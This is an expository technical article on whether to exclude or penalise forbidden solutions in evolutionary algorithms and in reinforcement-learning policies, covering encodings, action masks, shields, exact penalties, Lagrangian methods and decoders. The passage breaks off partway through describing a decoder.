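# Excluding forbidden actions versus penalising them: a rule from evolutionary computation applied to learned AI policies

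## The design rule and its counterpart in trained policies

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem and improves it by variation and selection. Engineers use such algorithms to design aircraft wings and to plan production schedules and delivery routes when exact methods fail or take too long. Nearly all of these problems have forbidden solutions, such as a design that puts two parts in the same space or a schedule that gives one machine two jobs at once. The algorithm's designer can represent candidates in a form that cannot express a forbidden one, or can allow forbidden candidates and lower their scores. The usual advice is to exclude forbidden candidates where possible and penalise the rest.

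Designers of learned systems, such as a robot controller that improves by trial and error, face the same choice. They can lower the training score whenever the system does something forbidden, or remove forbidden actions from its possible outputs. Despite this similarity, it is uncertain whether the older advice carries over, because a trained system keeps acting long after the search that produced it has ended.

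### How a chromosome stands for a solution

A run usually starts from random candidates. The program scores each one with a fitness function, picks parents, favouring high scores, and makes offspring by mixing the parents' data (crossover) and changing some of it at random (mutation). Offspring replace weaker candidates, and the cycle repeats until a good enough solution turns up or time runs out. Only the fitness function tells the program what the designer wants. *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* (Jakob, 2021), a guide based on thirty years of applications, gives the example of ship design. Everyone involved assumes that a ship must float, but if the fitness function leaves that out, the search may well return ships that are too heavy to float.

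A chromosome is the data structure that encodes one candidate solution, and its parts are called genes. Before the program can score a chromosome, other code has to build a solution from it, a step that Jakob calls interpretation. In a scheduling task, the chromosome might hold an order of jobs and a delay for some of them, and interpretation turns these into a timetable. Mutation and crossover work on the chromosome, while the fitness function scores the timetable. The designer of the encoding therefore decides, before the search begins, which solutions the search can produce.

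Designers commonly ask four things of a well-suited chromosome:

1. It can reach every admissible point in the search space.
2. It covers only the search space and nothing else, so that there is little or no redundancy.
3. Small changes in the chromosome cause only small changes in the solution, a property called strong causality.
4. It excludes prohibited regions completely or as much as possible.

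The only indispensable requirement is that the encoding can reach every admissible point. Designers meet the others as far as the problem and their software allow. So even in evolutionary computation, the rule about excluding prohibited regions is not absolute, and it ranks below coverage. An encoding that excludes every forbidden solution but also some admissible ones fails the indispensable requirement.

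A change of encoding can remove most of the illegal codes. Suppose a variable may take only the values 28, 29 and 30. Written as an ordinary binary number, 29 is 11101, so the variable needs five bits. Five bits give 32 codes, of which only three are legal. If the chromosome stores the difference from 28 instead, two bits are enough. The codes 00, 01 and 10 stand for the three legal values, and only 11 is illegal. A random code is legal about 9 per cent of the time with five bits and 75 per cent of the time with two. Mutating a legal code by flipping one bit gives another legal value in 4 cases out of 15 with five bits and 4 out of 6 with two.

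The legal values and the fitness function are the same in both versions. The shorter code still leaves one illegal code, 11, because no number of bits gives exactly three codes. The designer has to give 11 a bad score or have the program change it to a legal code, which is a simple case of repair. The shorter code also doesn't improve causality everywhere, since going from 29 to 30 still means flipping two bits. An algorithm whose genes are whole numbers with limits avoids both problems, and Jakob expects a good algorithm of this kind to let users set limits that mutation respects.

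### What the advice rests on

Restrictions that tie several variables together are harder to handle than limits on a single variable, and Jakob's main examples involve such restrictions. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest tour that visits each city once. With nine cities, a chromosome of nine genes that could each name any city would have 387,420,489 possible settings, but only 362,880 of them, about one in a thousand, visit every city. If the chromosome instead holds each city number once, and mutation and crossover can only reorder them, every chromosome is a valid tour.

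In Jakob's layout example, the encoding that prevents forbidden layouts also excludes some admissible ones. The task is to fit triangles, squares, rectangles, circles and ovals onto a rectangular surface with as little waste as possible. Letting the algorithm choose the coordinates of each shape produces many overlaps, so Jakob has it choose only the order of the shapes, their rotation and their position across the width. The program then slides each shape along the surface until it touches another shape or the end, which makes overlaps impossible, and nudges inward any shape that sticks out over the side. As a result, no chromosome can represent a layout in which a shape stands clear of everything around it, although such a layout is admissible. Losing these layouts seems harmless when the aim is to save space, but someone has to make that judgement for this particular task.

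Jakob accepts penalties as an option that is always available, unlike clever encodings. He calls giving every forbidden candidate a fitness of zero the "simplest and also worst way" to penalise, because a candidate deep inside the forbidden region then scores no better when it moves towards the edge. Subtracting a fixed amount can also fail, because if the region contains a peak, candidates climb the lowered peak and stay there. A useful penalty has to shrink as a candidate approaches the boundary. Such a penalty can be laborious to build and can make the search harder, so he calls designing out at least some of the violations "the better option".

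The rule is a practitioner's judgement, based largely on one algorithm, GLEAM, and its extension. It concerns how well the search works. A forbidden timetable produced during the search wastes an evaluation but harms nobody, and an engineer can inspect the final timetable before anyone follows it. A system that learns by acting may cause harm while it learns, and there may be no chance to inspect its actions before it takes them.

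### Learned policies

A policy is a learned function from what a system observes to the action it takes, or to probabilities over actions. The usual way to train one by trial and error is reinforcement learning. The learning system, or agent, is in some state, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark of methods with hard safety guarantees, describe the setting by five ingredients: the states, the actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, the reward $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

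$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t),$$

the discounted sum of rewards over time. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. It has to try actions and see what follows, including, unless something prevents it, harmful ones.

Where the actions form a short list, a neural network typically computes one score per action, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

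$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

If a policy samples from three actions with logits 2, 1 and −5, and the last is forbidden, the forbidden action has a probability of about 0.0007. Over a thousand such decisions, the chance that the policy chooses it at least once is close to one half. A penalty in training lowers the forbidden action's logit, but its probability stays above zero as long as the logit is finite. An operator can remove this remaining probability by having the finished policy always take the action with the highest logit. Safety then depends on the forbidden action never having the highest logit in any state the system meets.

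### Where a prohibition can enter

There are three places to put it.

| Place | Effect on a forbidden action | During training | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The policy can take it, at a cost in score | Acts | Does not act; only what the policy learned remains |
| Output layer of the policy (a mask) | The policy cannot select it | Acts | Acts, if the operator keeps the mask |
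| Safety filter after the policy | The policy can select it, but the filter blocks or changes it | Acts if the designer includes it | Acts |

Krasowski and colleagues call prohibitions in the objective "soft constraints". The agent can still explore every action, so it can be unsafe during training, especially at the start. The resulting policy is usually safer but has no formal guarantee. However, the designer needs no model of the environment, because the agent learns from experience what to avoid. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes the guarantees of such training methods as "distributional", meaning that they concern behaviour across the range of situations and do not ensure that the policy respects the limit in every state once it is running.

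Masks and filters are both hard action constraints. They block any action they class as forbidden, whatever the policy has learned, so they must classify actions at every step. Krasowski and colleagues formalise this as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if a check has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject a safe action, but it must never pass an unsafe one. The verified actions are therefore a subset of the safe ones, sometimes a small one, and if the check can verify only one or a few actions, the agent cannot explore enough to learn properly. As with Jakob's free-standing shape, exclusion removes admissible options along with the forbidden ones.

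Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, show how a designer can compute the forbidden set from a model of the environment. For each state and action, their software computes the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. It forbids actions whose risk exceeds a threshold the user chooses. Their pre-shield passes the remaining actions to the learning algorithm as a mask. Their post-shield is a filter, as defined in the table. It lets the policy choose freely and replaces any forbidden choice with an allowed one. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a filter can move the choice to the nearest allowed value. A mask requires a learning algorithm that can accept one. The post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but the replaced actions can bias what the agent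 learns.

A designer can avoid that bias by training without the filter and adding it afterwards. However, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) points out that a filter used only at deployment can create a distribution shift, a difference between training and deployment conditions, because the policy was not trained with the filter correcting its actions.

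The mask is the closest of these devices to a well-designed chromosome, and the filter resembles repair. But the rule that a tour visits each city once stays the same throughout a run, while the actions that are dangerous change from state to state. Accelerating, for example, is fine on an empty road but can be dangerous in traffic. An action is often forbidden because of a consequence several steps away, and a check that looks one step ahead can miss it. A robot that is pushed, for instance, may lose its balance only moments later. In some states, which Pranger and Könighofer call dangerous, no acceptable action is left, and the mask falls back on the least risky actions available. Excluding forbidden actions therefore does not always exclude forbidden outcomes. The guarantee that Krasowski and colleagues prove holds for a system that starts in a state from which a verified safe course exists,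 under a model that covers everything relevant to safety.

### Three meanings of "safer"

When exclusion is compared with penalties, a "safer" policy can mean at least three things: fewer violations while the system learns, fewer in use under familiar conditions, or fewer in use under unfamiliar ones. A method can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

The case for exclusion is strong during training, provided that the model behind it is right. An agent with no prior knowledge of a penalty discovers it by incurring it. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents on a small grid with slippery tiles next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Agents with a mask, set to allow a risk of 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The agent with only the penalty reached a reasonable reward but kept falling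 into the lava throughout training. This may be partly because making rare accidents rarer adds little reward. Ignoring discounting, an agent that otherwise always reaches the goal gains only 0.018 in expected reward by cutting its accident rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. In a second grid, where an adversary patrolled a fixed route and could catch the agent, the penalised agent never learned to avoid it effectively.

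These conditions favour a mask. The software generated the safety model from the environment itself, so the two were certain to match, and the masked agents had information that the penalised agent had to learn by trial and error. The counts also come from training, when an agent still tries unlikely actions on purpose, so they are weak evidence of how a finished policy would behave.

The gap could be much narrower in familiar use. A penalised policy has already encountered most of the situations that matter and may rarely take a forbidden action. A mask still checks every action, but a policy trained behind one may never have needed to learn to avoid forbidden actions itself, which would matter if someone switched the mask off.

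It is hardest to judge which method is safer in unfamiliar conditions. Krasowski and colleagues cite evidence that learned policies perform poorly in states outside their training, and a penalty applied only during training cannot block a forbidden action there. A mask or filter still checks each action, but it relies on a model that the change in conditions may also have made wrong. The safer method then depends on whether the change does more damage to the policy's learned avoidance or to the model that defines what is forbidden.

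## Theory: when a penalty gives the same answer as an exclusion

Optimisation theory compares penalties with exclusion in an idealised case where the search always finds the best solution and the designer has stated the constraint correctly. In this case, a penalty can give exactly the same solution as an exclusion if it has a suitable shape and enough weight. The weight needed depends on what the system could gain by breaking the rule.

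### A limit on one variable

Suppose a system chooses a number $x$ to minimise $(x-2)^2$. The minimum is at $x=2$, but the largest permitted value is 1. Exclusion removes every value above 1 from the search, so the best remaining value is $x=1$.

A linear penalty keeps the forbidden values and adds a charge proportional to the excess over the limit:

$$(x-2)^2 + \kappa \max(0,\, x-1).$$

At the limit, raising $x$ lowers the original cost at a rate of 2 per unit and adds penalty at a rate of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, the best $x$ is 1.5, where the two rates are equal. With $\kappa$ at 2 or more, going past the limit never lowers the total, so the best $x$ is 1, the same as with exclusion, and the penalty is called exact.

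The threshold of 2 is the Lagrange multiplier at the solution. It is also called the shadow price of the constraint, meaning the gain per unit from loosening the constraint slightly. The lecture notes *The method of Lagrange multipliers* give the general theorem that the multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable value changes as the limit moves. In this example, moving the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the best achievable value from 1 to 0.81, a gain of 1.9 per unit, and the gain per unit approaches 2 as the move gets smaller.

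A quadratic penalty, $r \max(0, x-1)^2$, behaves differently. The minimum is at

$$x = 1 + \frac{1}{1+r},$$

so a weight of 9 leaves a violation of 0.1, a weight of 99 leaves 0.01, and no finite weight leaves none. The slope of this penalty is zero at the limit, which makes the first small step across it almost free. Jakob's advice that a penalty should shrink towards the boundary fits both shapes, but only the linear one still has a slope when it gets there.

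Machine learning often uses a simpler formula, a weighted sum, which adds $\kappa(x-1)$ whether or not $x$ exceeds the limit. This rewards the system for staying further below the limit than it has to. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this formula for non-negotiable requirements, but exempt penalties that apply only to violations. The table gives the best $x$ for each shape, first with the original target of 2 and then with a target of 4.

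| Weight | Linear, target 2 | Quadratic, target 2 | Weighted sum, target 2 | Linear, target 4 | Quadratic, target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.1 | −2.5 | 1 | 1.3 |

When the target moves from 2 to 4, the limit stays the same and exclusion still gives $x=1$. But the shadow price rises to 6, and a linear penalty of weight 3, which was large enough to hold the limit before, now gives $x=2.5$. The designer could not have predicted this from the earlier results, because every weight from 2 upwards had given the same answer. The quadratic penalty never held the limit exactly, but at weight 3 it now gives an answer closer to the limit than the linear one does, because it grows faster as the violation gets larger.

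A policy can run into this problem even when its task stays the same, because breaking a rule is worth more in some states than in others. A single weight used both in states with a target of 2 and in states with a target of 4 must be at least 6. Researchers have measured shadow prices in building control, as a later section describes, but designers rarely know them before training.

### Why not simply use a very large weight?

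The general proof is short. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, give it for convex problems in which at least one solution lies strictly inside the limit. Write the problem as minimising $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) \le 0$, with solution $x^*$ and multiplier $\lambda^*$. Convexity ensures that $x^*$ also minimises $f + \lambda^* g$ over all $x$, permitted or not. For any forbidden $x$, where $g(x)$ is positive, a weight $\kappa$ above $\lambda^*$ then gives

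$$f(x) + \kappa g(x) > f(x) + \lambda^* g(x) \ge f(x^*).$$

Every forbidden solution therefore scores worse than $x^*$. With several constraints, a single weight must exceed the largest multiplier, as *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) sets out. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the result to policies and allows the weight to equal the largest multiplier. An equal weight works in the example above but not always. If the task is to maximise $x$ subject to $x \le 1$, the multiplier is 1, and at a weight of exactly 1 every value above the limit scores the same as the limit itself.

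Without convexity, the shadow price can be a poor guide to the penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues use the problem of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the best permitted cost is about 0.87. They prove that no weighted sum finds this solution, because weights below 1 give $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and weights above 1 give 0, which is needlessly cautious. A linear penalty on the excess can find it, but only if the weight exceeds about 1.73, well above the shadow price of about 0.58. At a weight of 1, for example, the minimum is still at $\pi/2$, where the total is 0.5. The shadow price is too low because it describes small steps over the limit, and in this problem a large step reduces the cost more per unit of excess. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) rules out such cases by requiring that $f + \lambda^* g$ nowhere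 fall below $f(x^*)$.

In theory, a designer who doesn't know the shadow price can choose an enormous weight, but this can make training unstable or slow. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) reports that with a quadratic penalty, small weights always leave serious violations, while large ones tend to cause rapid oscillation and frequent violations. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, had less trouble with large weights. They also used a quadratic penalty, training agents to explore a small grid as evenly as possible under a safety limit. In their theory, keeping the violation below $\varepsilon$ calls for a weight that grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, much as in the one-variable example. As they raised the weight, violations fell steadily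 and how well the finished agents explored barely changed, but training took about 10,000 rounds at a weight of 100, compared with 3,500 at a weight of 0.1. Designers of evolutionary algorithms sometimes raise the weight gradually during a run, as the next section describes.

### Constraints on an expected total

The usual way to state a limit for a policy is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ to the states, actions, transition function, reward and discount factor of ordinary reinforcement learning. The cost might be 1 for a forbidden action and 0 for any other. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that achieves

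$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

This problem is not convex in the parameters of a neural network. However, as Milosevic and colleagues explain, a policy for finitely many states and actions can also be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear programme, for which a finite penalty weight is enough. In the simplest case, the limit is zero, and subtracting $\kappa$ from the reward for each forbidden action is a linear penalty on the excess. If a permitted action is always available and $\kappa$ exceeds the total immediate and later gain from any one forbidden action, the optimal policy never takes a forbidden action.

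The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. It looks for

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $J_c$ the expected total cost. After each change to the policy, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The penalty weight (the multiplier) rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) note in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed penalty weight is the special case in which the multiplier stays constant.

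In the one-variable example with a step size $\eta$ of 1, the multiplier starts at 0 and climbs towards 2, while $x$ falls from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 as it approaches the limit of 1. If the target moved to 4 during training, the multiplier would climb to 6 and $x$ would return to the limit. If the target moved after training, $x$ would not return, because the multiplier would no longer be updated. With $\eta = 4$, $x$ alternates between 2 and 0 indefinitely, so it averages exactly 1 but is far over the limit half the time.

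Real training runs show similar swings. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute them to a delay in the multiplier, which becomes large enough only after the policy has been unsafe for a while and then stays high after the policy has recovered. Wolf and colleagues object that some guarantees for such methods cover only the average over a run, although an operator deploys a single policy. On their grid, 92 per cent of the policies saved late in training with their penalty method kept the violation to 0.01 or less, compared with 51 per cent for a competing Lagrangian method that they had also tuned.

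Ramirez and colleagues report a result that favours the Lagrangian method. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent, and tried the same 20 values as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the fixed weights hit the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. Accuracy was 84 per cent at the target and 74 per cent with the fixed weight that came nearest to it. However, the fixed weights were used in a weighted sum, and a finer search might have found one that worked. Together with the grid experiment, this suggests that whether it is better to adjust the weight automatically depends on the type of penalty and the task.

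At best, both methods solve the problem as stated, and the constraint limits only an average. Suppose each episode consists of one decision. The forbidden action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, the permitted action has a reward and cost of zero, and the limit on average cost is 0.05. The optimal policy then takes the forbidden action in 5 per cent of episodes. The formulation allows this, so it is not a training failure. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the optimum may mix rare catastrophes with long stretches of excessive caution. In a simulated driving task, an agent they trained under an average limit had a mean cost slightly below the limit but exceeded it in many episodes, sometimes by more than a factor of two.

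Other formulations aim to keep nearly every episode within budget. Sauté RL, a 2022 method that Moghimi and Ávila Pires summarise, lets the policy observe its running total cost and penalises going over budget with a weight that grows during training. Its successor, Simmer, keeps the running total but changes the budget in stages. Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the expected excess, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, X-b)]$, where $X$ is an episode's total cost and $b$ its budget, so an episode under budget cannot offset one over budget. In the driving task, this made large overruns much rarer, with a fairly small loss of reward. A policy needs to observe its running total to become more careful as the budget runs out.

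A per-episode budget still allows forbidden actions unless it is zero. If the budget is a total cost of 25 and each forbidden action has a cost of 1, the policy may take 25 of them in each episode. When the budget is zero, limiting the average cost is equivalent to limiting the cost of each episode, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in practically every episode.

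### The probability that remains

A softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so it cannot meet a limit of zero if it ever reaches a state with a forbidden action. Wolf and colleagues prove that softmax policies can get arbitrarily close to any fixed policy, including one that never takes a certain action, but the logits must grow without bound as the gap shrinks. With two actions, the forbidden one has a probability of 0.001 when its logit is 6.9 below the other's, and 0.00001 when it is 11.5 below.

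Training also slows down as the probability falls. If the forbidden action scores $-\kappa$ and the policy's average score is $\bar{R}$, the gradient of the expected score with respect to the forbidden logit is

$$-p\,(\kappa + \bar{R}),$$

where $p$ is the action's current probability. The less likely the action, the weaker the push against it. With plain gradient ascent, $p$ falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so another tenfold reduction takes about ten times as much training. A larger $\kappa$ speeds this up but cannot bring $p$ to zero. The exact-penalty theorem still describes the optimum correctly, but this optimum lies at an infinite difference in logits, which training never reaches.

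If each step independently carries a probability $p$ of a forbidden action, the chance of at least one in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the chance of at least one violation in a run is about 63 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent requires a $p$ of about 0.00001. Real steps are not independent, and violations may cluster in a few difficult states. For the same average rate, clustering means that fewer runs have any violations, but those runs have more of them. The calculation applies to policies that sample their actions, not to those that always take the highest-scoring one.

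### Ending the reward when a violation occurs

Some designers cut off the agent's reward after a violation instead of subtracting a penalty. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. At each step, a violation ends all further reward with a probability $\delta$ that depends on the size of the worst current violation. They capped $\delta$ at 25 per cent for limits such as walking speed and joint torque, and at 100 per cent for falls, collisions and excessive foot impacts, which they called "hard" constraints. These constraints shape training but block no actions afterwards, so they are not hard action constraints in the sense used here.

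This method can interfere with other penalties. Suppose that the reward at each step is a task reward $r^+$ minus a penalty $\lambda\psi$ for power use. The training algorithm multiplies the whole reward by $1-\delta$, so the agent receives

$$(1-\delta)\,r^+ - (1-\delta)\,\lambda\psi.$$

A violation therefore shrinks the power penalty as well, and at $\delta = 1$ the penalty disappears. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that this happens when the penalty matters most, since the fast, forceful movements that break the limits also use a lot of power. The incentive can even reverse, because an agent that expects mostly negative rewards does best to end them quickly. For example, a step with a task reward of 0.5 and a power penalty of 0.8 is worth −0.3. A violation with $\delta = 0.25$ raises this to −0.225, and one with $\delta = 1$ raises it to zero.

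They fix this by making every term non-negative. They replace the penalty on power use with a reward for saving power, proportional to $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where the constant $\mu$ sets the scale. A violation can then never raise the total. However, the reward for saving power also shrinks by the factor $1-\delta$ during a violation, so the incentive to save power is still weaker then. The argument for this change is algebraic. The experiments vary the set of constraints but not the form of the rewards, so they don't show how much the change helped.

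The finished policy had no falls, collisions or excessive impacts in 5,000 ten-second episodes on easy terrain, although nothing blocked its actions. It exceeded the speed limit 11.58 per cent of the time, compared with 22.66 per cent for a policy trained without the milder constraints. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues had expected some speeding. At the limit of 0.25 metres per second, the robot needs the full ten seconds to cover the 2.5 metres to the farthest targets, so a policy that never exceeded the limit would miss some of them. Even a cap of 100 per cent imposes only a finite penalty, the loss of the reward the agent would otherwise have gone on to collect, and that penalty is small when little reward remains.

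### Conditions for the equivalence

The theorems compare optimal solutions, but training may stop well short of one. Milosevic and colleagues built an exact penalty into each update of their method and tested it on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. On two of the tasks, its average cost finished above the limit, at 53.4 and 37.9. The theorem applies to the exact solution of each update, which the algorithm only approximates from sampled experience. Ramirez and colleagues add that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may still break it on new data, whether the designer used a fixed penalty or a multiplier.

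The penalty also has to be calculated from the true violation. If a sensor in the one-variable example registers only half of any excess, a linear weight of 3 acts like 1.5, and $x$ settles at 1.25. A multiplier would correct this error, because it keeps rising as long as the sensor registers any excess. It would not correct a sensor that reads 0.2 too low. With that sensor, the penalty, the multiplier and the exclusion all allow $x = 1.2$.

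Finally, the designer has to know the constraint. If harm begins at 0.8 but the designer has set the limit at 1, all three methods settle at $x=1$. Exclusion does not require training to reach an optimum or anyone to guess the shadow price, but it still enforces the wrong limit if the designer sets one.

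## Experiments in evolutionary search

A penalty and an exclusion can have the same best solution, but evolutionary algorithms find it far more often with some methods than with others. Researchers have compared these methods mostly on problems with continuous variables and constraints written as formulas. They call a candidate feasible if it satisfies every constraint and infeasible otherwise.

A triangle with corners at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) can illustrate several of the methods. Here a candidate is a pair of numbers, and it is feasible if neither is negative and their sum is at most 1.

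### Discarding and penalising

The simplest method discards every infeasible candidate and generates another. It needs no penalty weight and no measure of how badly a candidate breaks the rules. Michalewicz's *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* reports a test on five problems in which at most 0.5 per cent of the search space was feasible. Discarding did worse than the other methods, even though its runs had the advantage of starting from feasible candidates.

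A static penalty keeps infeasible candidates and lowers their scores by a fixed formula. In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, Deb (1998) shows that the results depend heavily on the penalty's weight. The task was to choose four dimensions of a welded beam to minimise its cost, subject to five constraints. Deb ran a standard algorithm 50 times at each weight. When the weight was 1, 13 runs never found a feasible design, and only 3 came within 10 per cent of the lowest known cost. With large weights, every run found a feasible design, but most of these designs cost over 50 per cent more than the best known one. According to Deb, the first feasible candidate then has such an advantage that its offspring take over the population, and the search stops near that candidate.

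In theory, a penalty weight above the exact-penalty threshold can be as large as the designer likes, but too large a weight harms an evolutionary search, so the usual advice is to stay just above the threshold. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, points out that designers can rarely follow this advice because they often do not know exactly where the feasible region ends. Some static schemes use several weights for each constraint, one for each level of violation. One such scheme requires the designer to set 45 parameters for five constraints with four levels each.

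Dynamic penalties grow during the run. A well-known version scores a candidate in generation $t$ of a minimisation problem as

$$f(x) + (C t)^{\alpha} \sum_j v_j(x)^{\beta},$$

where $v_j$ is the amount by which the candidate violates constraint $j$. With $C = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$, the weight is 25 in generation 10 and 250,000 in generation 1,000. The idea is to let the search roam early and force it into the feasible region later. With these values and $\beta = 2$, however, Michalewicz found that some runs settled early on an infeasible candidate or on a feasible one far from the optimum. The low early weight can also draw the population towards the best solution of the unconstrained problem, which may be nowhere near the best feasible one.

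Adaptive penalties respond to the state of the search. Under one rule, the program checks whether the best candidate in each of the last few generations was feasible. If all were, it divides the penalty weight by a constant. If none were, it multiplies the weight by a different constant. Otherwise it leaves the weight unchanged. The Lagrange multiplier in the previous section works similarly.

### Repair and feasibility-preserving operators

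One way to repair an infeasible candidate is to move it towards a point known to be feasible. In the triangle, suppose the feasible point is (1/4, 1/4) and the candidate is (1, 1). The program first tries the point halfway between them, (0.625, 0.625), which is still infeasible. It then tries the point a quarter of the way from the feasible point to the candidate, (0.4375, 0.4375), which is feasible, so it stops there. Genocop III, a program by Michalewicz and a colleague, repairs candidates this way when they break nonlinear constraints.

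The program can use the repaired version only to score the original, or it can also put the repaired version into the population. Michalewicz, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Constrained Engineering Problems*, cite a rule of thumb that replacing 5 per cent of the originals with their repaired versions works best in many combinatorial problems. For Genocop III the best figure was 15 per cent, and later experiments on combinatorial problems often contradicted the 5 per cent rule. Where the best figure is this low, infeasible originals seem worth keeping. In scheduling, for instance, a useful rearrangement may take several mutations, some of which put two steps in a forbidden order. A program that corrects each forbidden order as soon as it appears can never complete such a rearrangement. Repair can also be impractical, since for most timetabling problems it can be as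 hard as the original task.

The original Genocop needs no repair because its mutation and crossover cannot produce a point outside the feasible region. It handles linear constraints and needs a feasible starting point. To mutate one variable, the program holds the others fixed, works out the range of values the constraints allow, and draws a new value from that range. For the point (0.3, 0.2) in the triangle, the first number can become anything from 0 to 0.8. Crossover takes a weighted average of two parents. Averaging (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7) equally gives (0.45, 0.4), which is also inside the triangle.

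The crossover works because the triangle is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear constraints always produce convex regions, but nonlinear ones may not. In a crescent, for example, the point halfway between the two tips lies outside. The method did well where it applied, and Michalewicz, in *The Significance of the Evaluation Function in Evolutionary Algorithms*, calls systems of this kind much more reliable than evolutionary methods that use penalties.

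### What makes a good decoder

A decoder leaves mutation and crossover unchanged but treats the chromosome as instructions for building a solution. It follows these instructions in a way that always produces a feasible solution.

Michalewicz gives a decoder for the knapsack problem of choosing the most profitable set of items within a weight limit. The program sorts the items by profit per unit of weight, and the chromosome has one bit per item. The decoder goes down the list and takes each item whose bit is 1 if it still fits. Suppose the limit is 10 and the items, in order, are A (weight 6, profit 9), B (5, 7), C (4, 5) and D (3, 3). Given the chromosome 1111, the decoder takes A, skips B because the total would be 11, adds C to reach 10, and skips D. Without the decoder, the same chromosome would mean taking all four items, which weigh 18.

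Kozieł and Michalewicz, in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Homomorphous Mappings, and Constrained Parameter Optimization*, list five conditions for a good decoder. Three match requirements for a chromosome given in the first section: full coverage, no codes for forbidden solutions, and strong causality, which they call locality. The other two are fast decoding and equal representation, which means that every feasible solution has the same number of codes. The knapsack decoder does not give equal representation, because 1010, 1011, 1110 and 1111 all produce the set A and C, while only 0101 produces B and D.

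Lawrence Davis, a researcher in genetic algorithms, objected that equal representation is too strong a demand. His example is graph colouring, where the chromosome is an ordering of the nodes and the decoder gives each node the first legal colour. This decoder cannot express a solution that leaves a node uncoloured when a colour was available, which Davis considers an advantage. The knapsack example also supports him, because four of the 16 codes lead to the best possible choice, A and C together, with a profit of 14.

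Davis's example lacks full coverage as well as equal representation. Leaving solutions out does no harm if the designer can show that they are never better than the ones that remain. The layout encoding in the first section, which cannot place a shape clear of its neighbours, relies on a similar judgement.

### The decoder of Kozieł and Michalewicz

Earlier decoders dealt with discrete choices, such as which items to pick or what order to put them in. Kozieł and Michalewicz built one for continuous variables. Each code is a point in a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, and the decoder stretches or squeezes the cube to fill the feasible region exactly.

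1. Choose a reference point $r$ inside the feasible region. The centre of the cube will stand for this point.
2. Take a code $y$ and compute how many times its own length it could extend before reaching the surface of the cube: $t_{\max} = 1/\max_i |y_i|$.
3. Starting at $r$, move in the direction of $y$ and find the multiple $\tau_{\max}$ at which $r + \tau_{\max}\, y$ lies on the edge of the feasible region. The program does this by binary search, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the edge.
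4. Return the solution $x = r + \tau y$, where $\tau = \tau_{\max}/t_{\max}$.

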